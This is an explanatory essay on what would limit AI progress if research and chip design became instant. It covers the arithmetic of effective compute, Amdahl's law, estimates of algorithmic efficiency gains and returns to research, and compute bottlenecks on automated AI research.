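# What would limit AI scaling if design work were no longer slow: compute, power, data and algorithms

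## What remains to limit AI once design work is fast

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its answers match examples or score well on tasks. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single sum or product of decimal numbers). Training compute for the largest models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, according to *AI in 2030*, a forecast by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. This growth depends on specialised chips such as Nvidia's GPUs, the factories that make them, and the data centres and power stations that keep them running. Researchers have also kept finding methods that reach the same performance with less arithmetic.

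AI systems now do a growing part of that research. This could lead to what researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one.

Suppose all the thinking in AI research and chip design took almost no time, and nothing else changed. A new training method, the code for it, the layout of a processor and the plans for a factory would each be ready within hours. Factories and power stations would still take years to build, a training run would still occupy its chips for months, and an experiment would still have to run before anyone knew its result. What would then set the pace of AI? The Decoder reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has sketched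 a similar scenario, in which AI improves itself without human help and only compute limits the speed. Design work is already getting faster, but in late 2026 it is still far from instant.

The thought experiment is less exaggerated than it may seem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many automated researchers existing chips could support. It puts OpenAI's capacity alone at about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. In one test on AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's day. That implies 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes expert-level AI systems that need no more computing power to run than today's, and such systems do not yet exist. Running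 them would also complicate the thought experiment, because it would occupy chips that could otherwise be used to train models or test ideas.

### The arithmetic of effective compute

Five factors multiply to give the effective compute of a training run:

effective compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × run time × algorithmic efficiency

The first four factors give the physical training compute. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves; the chip spends the rest of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how far methods have improved since some base year. It doubles when the same result takes half the FLOP. In an invented example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms have become ten times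 as efficient since the base year, the run is equivalent to 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP with base-year algorithms.

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor that depends most on design. A better method is text, and chips already in service can use it in the next run. Utilisation also depends largely on software and layout, but it cannot exceed 100%, so a laboratory at 40% can improve it by at most a factor of 2.5. FLOP/s per chip depends on both design and manufacturing, because a faster chip adds nothing until a factory has made it in quantity, and the chips already installed stay as they are. The number of chips depends on building rather than design. Run time is calendar time, so a laboratory can double it only by waiting twice as long for its model.

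Since the factors multiply, doubling any one of them has the same effect as doubling any other, and for a while one can make up for another. Epoch AI expected the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips to grow 2.3 times a year, well below the four to five times a year for training compute. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for now because a frontier run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was running. If both trends held, a single run would take up every such chip on Earth after five to seven years.

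The identity omits data, though a run without suitable data wastes its compute. Its factors are also not independent. Researchers find better algorithms largely by experiment, which takes chips and run time. Epoch AI cites some evidence that discovering algorithmic advances depends on growing compute, and calls this a key uncertainty in its forecast. Chan and colleagues add that some improvements pay off only at scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improves on older designs much more in large runs than in small ones. A measured rise in algorithmic efficiency may therefore be partly due to chips added in the same years.

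### Binding constraints and Amdahl's law

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits progress, so adding more of any other input helps little. A laboratory with a thousand untested ideas and enough chips for only ten experiments gains almost nothing from another thousand ideas.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard arithmetic for such cases in the 1960s, when he asked how much a program gains from extra processors. Speeding up one part of a process leaves the duration of the rest untouched. Take a research project that is half thought and half waiting:

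Suppose an AI research project takes ten weeks, with five spent thinking and five spent running experiments. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take five weeks because the experiments would take as long as before.

Even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the speed of the project. Thinking ten times as fast achieves most of that gain, cutting the project to 5.5 weeks. In general, if work that takes a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster, with a ceiling of 1 / (1 − p).

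The answer is very sensitive to p, labour's share of the original time, and people close to the work disagree about it. In a LessWrong discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a reader supposes that half of the original work is something other than coding and concludes that no speed-up in coding could more than double the output. Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 that doubling its overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed, or something like fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replied with a guess of about fivefold. Under Amdahl's formula, the fortyfold figure implies that labour took up 51% of the original time and the fivefold figure implies 62%, so a difference of eleven points in the share changes the required speed-up by a factor of eight. Chan and colleagues say companies should disclose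 how they divide research spending between people and compute.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed mix of thinking and experiments, but a laboratory whose design work was fast would change that mix. Its researchers could reason for longer before each experiment, run smaller experiments and drop the least promising ones. Economists measure the scope for such substitution with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 no substitution is possible and Amdahl's ceiling holds exactly. Higher values raise the ceiling, but one remains for any σ below 1.

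### Three feedback loops and their delays

Fast design, taken as given so far, would in practice come from better AI and would in turn help produce better AI. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three such feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and code. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs accelerators, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their finest patterns. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

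| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | about 50% | about 12 |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories: months; printing a new stock of chips: many months | about 65% | about 6 |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | about 80% | about 5 with energy captured on Earth |

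The probabilities and the room for growth are the essay's own very rough estimates, and the probabilities leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. A loop accelerates when doubling the research put in more than doubles what comes out, so that each doubling arrives sooner than the last. The table is still informative because it shows that the fastest loop is also the most likely to fade, while the loop most likely to keep accelerating takes years to complete a single cycle.

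Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill include only cognitive work in the chip technology loop, so instant design removes the thinking time from software and chip technology, keeps their other delays, and leaves chip production unchanged. Those delays vary considerably within a loop. Fine-tuning and other adjustments after the main training run can take days. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia layout at once, but ASML has to build an improved machine, and the chipmaker has to install it, before it prints anything.

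The writers expect AI to automate the work with the shortest delays first, starting with software, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work is wholly digital, and AI laboratories can train on records of their own workflows. Chip engineers learn through apprenticeship at other companies, and their experiments are physical. Automating production requires capable robots. The writers think it plausible that software progress will surge, fade after about three orders of magnitude, and be followed by a long wait for hardware. They also expect AI to shorten the delays, for instance by finding quicker ways to build factories, so today's figures describe the start of the process better than its later stages.

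### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, concentrate on the software loop and name four frictions that push against it:

- Diminishing returns: each further advance takes more research than the last, and additional researchers duplicate one another's work.
- Compute and data: experiments need chips, training needs material to learn from, and slow growth in either may hold software back.
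- Hard-to-automate tasks: whatever AI cannot do stays at human speed.
- Slow processes: a long training run takes its time however able the system that planned it.

Their evidence on these limits is uneven. Historical estimates of diminishing returns lean towards acceleration, with wide margins of error. For compute, nobody has established whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs or whether small experiments remain a good guide to large ones. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible in the first case and possible in the second. The data problem varies by field. An AI system can check within minutes or hours whether a change to some code made it faster, but it may have to wait for laboratory results to test a claim in biology. For hard-to-automate tasks, they rely on a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both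 software and hardware research overcomes the bottleneck, and they know of no data on which tasks will resist automation. They have no direct evidence on slow processes.

Instant design would remove the third friction wherever the stubborn task is mental, but it would not reduce the fourth. It would make the second worse, because more ideas would be waiting for chips at once. Diminishing returns would remain, but harder problems would require more experiments rather than more years of study.

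### How far automation has come

AI now writes most of the laboratories' code and does a minority of their research, by their own figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed there with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says AI assists in practically every part of the company, but its GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish in hours or days. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that no system can yet design and develop its own successor alone, and it sees the most senior human work as deciding which problems deserve attention.

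AI's share of the work is a poor guide to how much it speeds the work up, as Amdahl's law would suggest. In August 2026 Anthropic still estimated its acceleration at less than twofold. The most thorough outside check came in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Improvement on the company's index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

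The number is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real gain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR gives those polls very little weight, and gains in individual output may not carry over to the company as a whole.

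Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of baseline progress into one. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company declared the threshold met on 10 November, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, though Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, lean against this. A sustained doubling is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but it rests on about a year of data from one company. An intelligence explosion would require more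 than that. Chan and colleagues judged in September that productivity gains were not yet large enough to start one, though newer systems were probably getting close.

METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but that it has little confidence in this conclusion and its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the work. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

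## How much better algorithms can get from the same chips

A developer with instant design work and no new chips would depend almost entirely on better algorithms. In nearly all published estimates, algorithmic efficiency rises severalfold each year, but researchers disagree about how much of that came from new ideas and how much from running existing ideas on more chips. Faster design work would supply only the new ideas, so how much it could achieve without more chips depends heavily on that split.

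### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much training compute older and newer methods needed to reach the same target, such as a test score. They count every improvement that reduces the compute needed, whether it comes from better algorithms or better training data.

Hernandez and Brown applied this to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019 than training the original had, which means the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the performance target. An old design can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so newer designs appear to save little. But the old design may be unable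 to reach a hard target with almost any amount of compute, in which case nearly all the improvement looks algorithmic.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure in language models. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) become too easy for new models within a year or two. No one has spent a modern budget on a 2012 design to see how well it would do. Researchers therefore collect data on published models and infer how much compute the old methods would have needed. Some track which model reaches a given score with the least training compute at each date. Others fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and time.

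### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so algorithms became roughly 3 times as efficient each year. Pooling their ten best statistical models gave a wide 95% interval for the halving time, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. At the short end, efficiency would grow about 250 times a year, and at the long end 1.6 times.

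This figure covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, which later teaches it to follow instructions or reason through problems. The analysis also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, cites Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

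Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability, here written K, depends on its training compute F as follows:

K = k log F + b

In this formula, k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Models in one family use the same methods and differ only in size and compute, so the researchers could find k by comparing them. They could then use k to calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168. The compute required for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

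The value of k is poorly supported because only three model families had enough data, all of them from Meta's LLaMA series and each with just four models. LLaMA 2 alone gives an estimate of 4 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the higher result but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got about 9 times a year.

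Their scale also allows a rough estimate of how fast models would improve if training compute stopped growing. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, of which algorithms contributed 0.3 in the central estimate, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. If algorithms still contributed 0.3 units a year without compute growth, progress would continue at a little over half its recent pace.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, its analysis tracks the model that reached each score with the least training compute, using releases from 2023 to 2025. The median reduction across scores is 16-fold a year, and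 a weighted average is about 60-fold.

Unlike a leader, followers know the goal is attainable, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance using 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis, but MIRI included them, which is reasonable for a question about catching up.

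MIRI's rates for individual scores range from 2 to 30,000 times a year, so a single unusual model can matter a lot. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, set the starting point for one score. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band with much less compute, but algorithms had not become ten times as efficient in that week. A critic on LessWrong questioned the role of Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model. A later rerun of the analysis in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* excluded both models. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The analysis also scores reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is offset by the extra compute needed to run them.

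| Estimate | What it tracks | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.6× to 250× |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, without distilled ones | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest way to match an existing capability, 2023 to 2025 | 16× (median), 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× around an overall guess of 20× |
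| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Much of the spread in the central figures comes from what people chose to measure. The catch-up rate is too high for a leading developer with a fixed stock of chips and nobody to copy. The 2024 figure is probably too low for current models, because post-training has become much more important since the period it covers. Epoch AI's figure of 10 is one writer's best guess, and the writer admits it might change from one day to the next.

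Some simpler checks point to the lower end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, scores far better on a test of general knowledge than GPT-3 did in 2020 with the same training compute, which implies an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of running models. The evidence supports only a rough figure of several times a year.

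### Gains that appear only at large scale

If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, they would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. In its review, Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms do not look very different. Better data could explain part of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. Methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run may explain another part.

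In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the value of individual improvements by removing them. In these experiments, called ablations, they replaced one part of a modern model with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same result. They tested five parts of a small transformer and its training procedure, including the way it represents word order and the rule that adjusts the model's parameters after each training step. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

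With all the improvements combined, including the transformer, training was 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The team could not test better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, or mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Including published estimates for these brings the total to about 76. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

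Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage in compute efficiency grew from about 8 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget of a notable model in 2023, gives 352 times. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that earlier advice had led developers to train models on too little text for their size. Correcting this saves a further factor of 3.7, and the saving also grows with scale. All other improvements contribute a factor of 2.6.

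Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the doublings. At a budget of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20 times over the whole period, less than hardware improved in a decade of Moore's law.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends partly on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last but otherwise alike. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to grow by about 63% a year, even though the algorithm stays the same, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale. They remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

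These numbers rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while GPT-3 had 175 billion, and Epoch AI called a leap of five orders of magnitude in compute "heroic" in its review. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, since few people have studied how to scale them. They also ran no experiments on data and included methods only up to 2023, so their result doesn't cover reasoning models. The finding that some gains grow with scale is therefore better supported than the 88% figure.

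### If training compute stopped growing

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Their extrapolation suggests that for a developer with a fixed, 2023-sized compute budget from the start, the arrival of the transformer would have made training 352 times as efficient at once. Real developers gained a factor of about 77 at 2017 levels of compute and the rest as they bought more chips. For the developer with the fixed budget, everything else in the reconstruction would have added less than a factor of ten after the transformer arrived.

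At fixed compute, progress would come in rare jumps from new architectures, with slow improvement between them. Past progress looked smoother because growing compute made old inventions more valuable each year. Instant design might bring the next jump sooner, but it could not replace the steady gains that came from growing compute.

A new method might also need more compute than anyone has. In an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme version of this problem. Under the usual formula for effective compute, a tenfold improvement in algorithms always has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. In their alternative, better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to support them. A burst of automated research would then produce methods that couldn't be used until more chips arrived.

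Recent progress suggests that the real situation is less severe. Epoch AI's review notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Automated researchers might also find many small improvements that work at any scale, or a design that makes unusually good use of today's compute budgets. The review suggests that this is probably hard, since people would otherwise have done it already. That argument is reasonable for thousands of human researchers but weaker for millions of automated ones. However, some good methods would look no better than existing ones in small tests, so finding them could take a lot of chips.

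### When better algorithms speed up research

Historical rates of progress reflect the work of human researchers. Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms also enlarge the research workforce, because the same chips can run more researchers. To model this loop, economists adapt an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of ideas. Both Chan and colleagues and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, use a version of it:

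dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. C is the compute that runs the automated researchers, and CA is their effective number, so doubling efficiency on the same chips doubles the workforce. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ describes crowding. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but increases it by less if λ is below 1. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

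Hold C fixed and divide both sides by A to get the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Only the last factor changes over time. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises, and if the two are equal, A grows exponentially at a steady rate. Researchers usually define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β, so progress accelerates when r > 1. Doubling the cumulative research input yields r doublings of efficiency.

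By the same equation, when A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ = 1, then r = 1.5 makes β 2/3, and each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. With r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last.

These small differences compound. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, close to the central rate Ho and colleagues found. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would then take 45 months at r = 1, about 20 months at r = 1.5, and more than nine years at r = 0.8.

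At r = 1.5, the equation predicts infinite efficiency within 22 months, because each doubling takes so much less time than the last that all of them fit within that period. No real system will do this. Ord treats the prediction as a sign that something missing from the equation must take over earlier, as overcrowding ends a population's exponential growth. The power-law form is also an assumption. He shows that if dA/dt were proportional to A log A, growth would outpace every exponential but never reach infinity in finite time.

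Ord's paper uses r for the exponent of A when C is fixed, which is 1 + λ − β. The examples with r = 1.5 and r = 0.8 have r = 1.33 and r = 0.75 in his notation. Both versions of r cross 1 where λ equals β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values are not otherwise interchangeable.

The equation has no term for the chips that experiments need, and it treats each improvement as taking effect without waiting for a new model to finish training. Both simplifications could overstate progress. However, the equation also leaves out gains in intelligence, since it describes a growing number of equally able researchers. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion and suggests that it may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

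### What the evidence says about r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from historical data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill compared past progress in three subfields of AI with the growth of each subfield's research workforce, which they estimated by counting distinct paper authors.

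Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, which favours acceleration, but the 90% intervals are much less conclusive: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last rules out a loop that fades. Counting authors can also mislead, because a narrow definition of a subfield misses people whose work in neighbouring areas helped, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Ho and Whitfill describe the data behind the debate as shakier than most people realise and see experiments as the best way to improve it.

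Chan and colleagues average the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months. The calculation assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that r stays constant and that neither compute nor data runs short.

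The 17-month figure depends on some debatable inputs. Ord gives 1 as the upper limit for λ in this kind of model, because a value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. With λ set to 1 and the same ratio r, the time rises to about 23 months. With λ still at 1, it is about 37 months for the lowest central estimate of r and 14 months for the highest. Starting from the 2024 study's doubling time of eight months instead of 4.5 would multiply any of these figures by almost 1.8. The model still gives tenfold acceleration within a few years under all these changes, but not if r is below 1.

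Scale-dependent algorithms are a serious reason to suspect that r is lower than estimated. Research labour and training compute grew together in the historical data, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from running old ideas on more chips. If growing compute accounts for more than 17% of the past doublings in efficiency, an estimate of 1.2 falls below 1 at fixed compute. For an estimate of 1.9, the share would have to exceed 47%. The transformer's growing advantage after 2017 suggests that the share is well above zero, but nobody has measured it for current methods.

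Other corrections would raise r. Most estimates neglect post-training and better tools for AI agents. Earlier estimates also assumed threefold algorithmic progress a year. Because r counts doublings, assuming tenfold progress instead would slightly more than double those estimates. Chan and colleagues add that capability gains may matter more than a count of researchers suggests, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

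A also stands for two different things. In existing estimates of r, it is the efficiency of training, but the number of researchers that a given set of chips can run depends on the efficiency of running a finished model. Nobody knows whether research improves both at the same rate. Economists have also tested equations of this type mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates the equations would have to describe here.

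Epoch AI's review weighs the faster measured progress against the fact that the sources of that progress depend on scale, and concludes that a software-driven explosion is less likely than its writer previously thought, though still possible. It gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. On the historical evidence alone, acceleration after full automation looks somewhat more likely than not, but it is closer to an open question when compute is held constant, which is the case that matters here.

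### The ceiling on software efficiency

However large r is at first, it must fall below 1 as algorithms approach the best the hardware allows. The essay on three types of intelligence explosion estimates that software could still improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, counted from the point where AI has fully automated AI research. It equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about a tenfold increase in effective compute each year.

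The argument that algorithms can improve this much starts from human learning. A common estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s, give or take a factor of 100. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person who becomes an expert researcher by age 30 has used roughly 10^24 FLOP. Frontier training runs already exceed 10^26 FLOP. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore cut training compute by a factor of at least 100, and by more if the first AI system able to automate research needs a larger run than today's.

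Most of the 12 would then have to come from algorithms far more efficient than the brain. There is probably some room to improve on the brain, since people spend only part of their lives learning, cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another, and die with most of what they know. But these limitations do not tell us whether the possible improvement is tenfold or a billionfold.

Even the comparison with the brain is loose. Estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude, and the calculation ignores whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. A person also masters only one or two fields with those 10^24 FLOP, whereas a language model learns something about nearly all of them. Forethought's range of 6 to 16 is its researchers' judgement, which they used as an input to a simulation, so the simulation's results can't confirm it. The figure of 12 is best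 read as a guess that algorithms are far from their limit.

The exact height of the ceiling may not matter much for the next few years. At a 6-fold improvement each year, even the low estimate of 6 orders of magnitude would take almost eight years to use up, although a strongly accelerating loop could get there much sooner. Progress would also start to slow well before the ceiling, once r drops below 1. If software surged by only the three orders of magnitude that Forethought's researchers consider plausible, it would stall with most of the supposed room unused.

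## Whether automated researchers need more chips for experiments

The growth equation behind r includes researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. If a laboratory added millions of automated researchers but no chips, each would have only a tiny share of the existing chips for testing ideas. Progress would then depend on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software-driven explosion, though he thinks such an explosion is plausible.

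### Why ideas need chips

Researchers can't reliably predict from theory alone whether a change to a model's design or training will improve it. They usually train one small model with the change and one without, compare the two, and repeat the test with larger models if the result looks good.

Some ideas need almost no compute to test. A programmer who rewrites a kernel, the low-level code for a single operation on a chip, can time the new version straight away. A new architecture takes much more compute to judge, because its advantage may appear only in large runs, as the transformer's did.

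*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expects AI to help most with improvements that take little compute to check. If AI improves only those, progress speeds up for a while, then stalls on whatever AI has not improved, as Amdahl's law predicts. The paper calls this temporary speedup a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because a method is close to its limit.

### How laboratories divide their chips

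A frontier lab uses its chips for experiments, final training runs, AI systems that do research, and serving customers. Published figures always combine some of these uses.

The most recent figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, up from about half in the same period a year earlier. Anthropic also says that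 customers want more compute than it has. Each dollar spent on serving brought in almost seven dollars of revenue on average, so the company also loses sales when it uses chips for experiments.

Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the research portion. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the division for three other companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of that went to the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu inferred the cost of the final runs from FLOP counts, rental prices and assumed utilisation, so the margins of error are wide. For instance, leaving out one family of MiniMax models reduces the company's share to about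 12%.

The remaining 77% to 90% covers experiments, generating training data, and training models that are never released. Experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because failed jobs and debugging leave chips idle more often than in final runs. Even so, a laboratory that gave up its final training runs would free only a small part of its R&D budget for more experiments.

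Very little is known about how much compute goes to automated research labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models that write code for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months. That could be a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from nearly nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. At that rate, spending would come to $150,000 over 250 working days.

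### The ceiling on fast thinking

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. The usual choice for this question has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is research labour from people and AI systems, and K is research compute, meaning the chips and time available for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means that σ is below 1.

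Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, the labour term disappears, and the pace approaches a ceiling:

Y = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−10), or 1,024. At ρ = −0.2 it is 0.5^(−5), or 32, and at ρ = −0.5 it is 0.5^(−2), or 4. In the last case, even an unlimited number of researchers could make progress only four times as fast as today.

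| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32× | 1,000× | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 24× | 32× |
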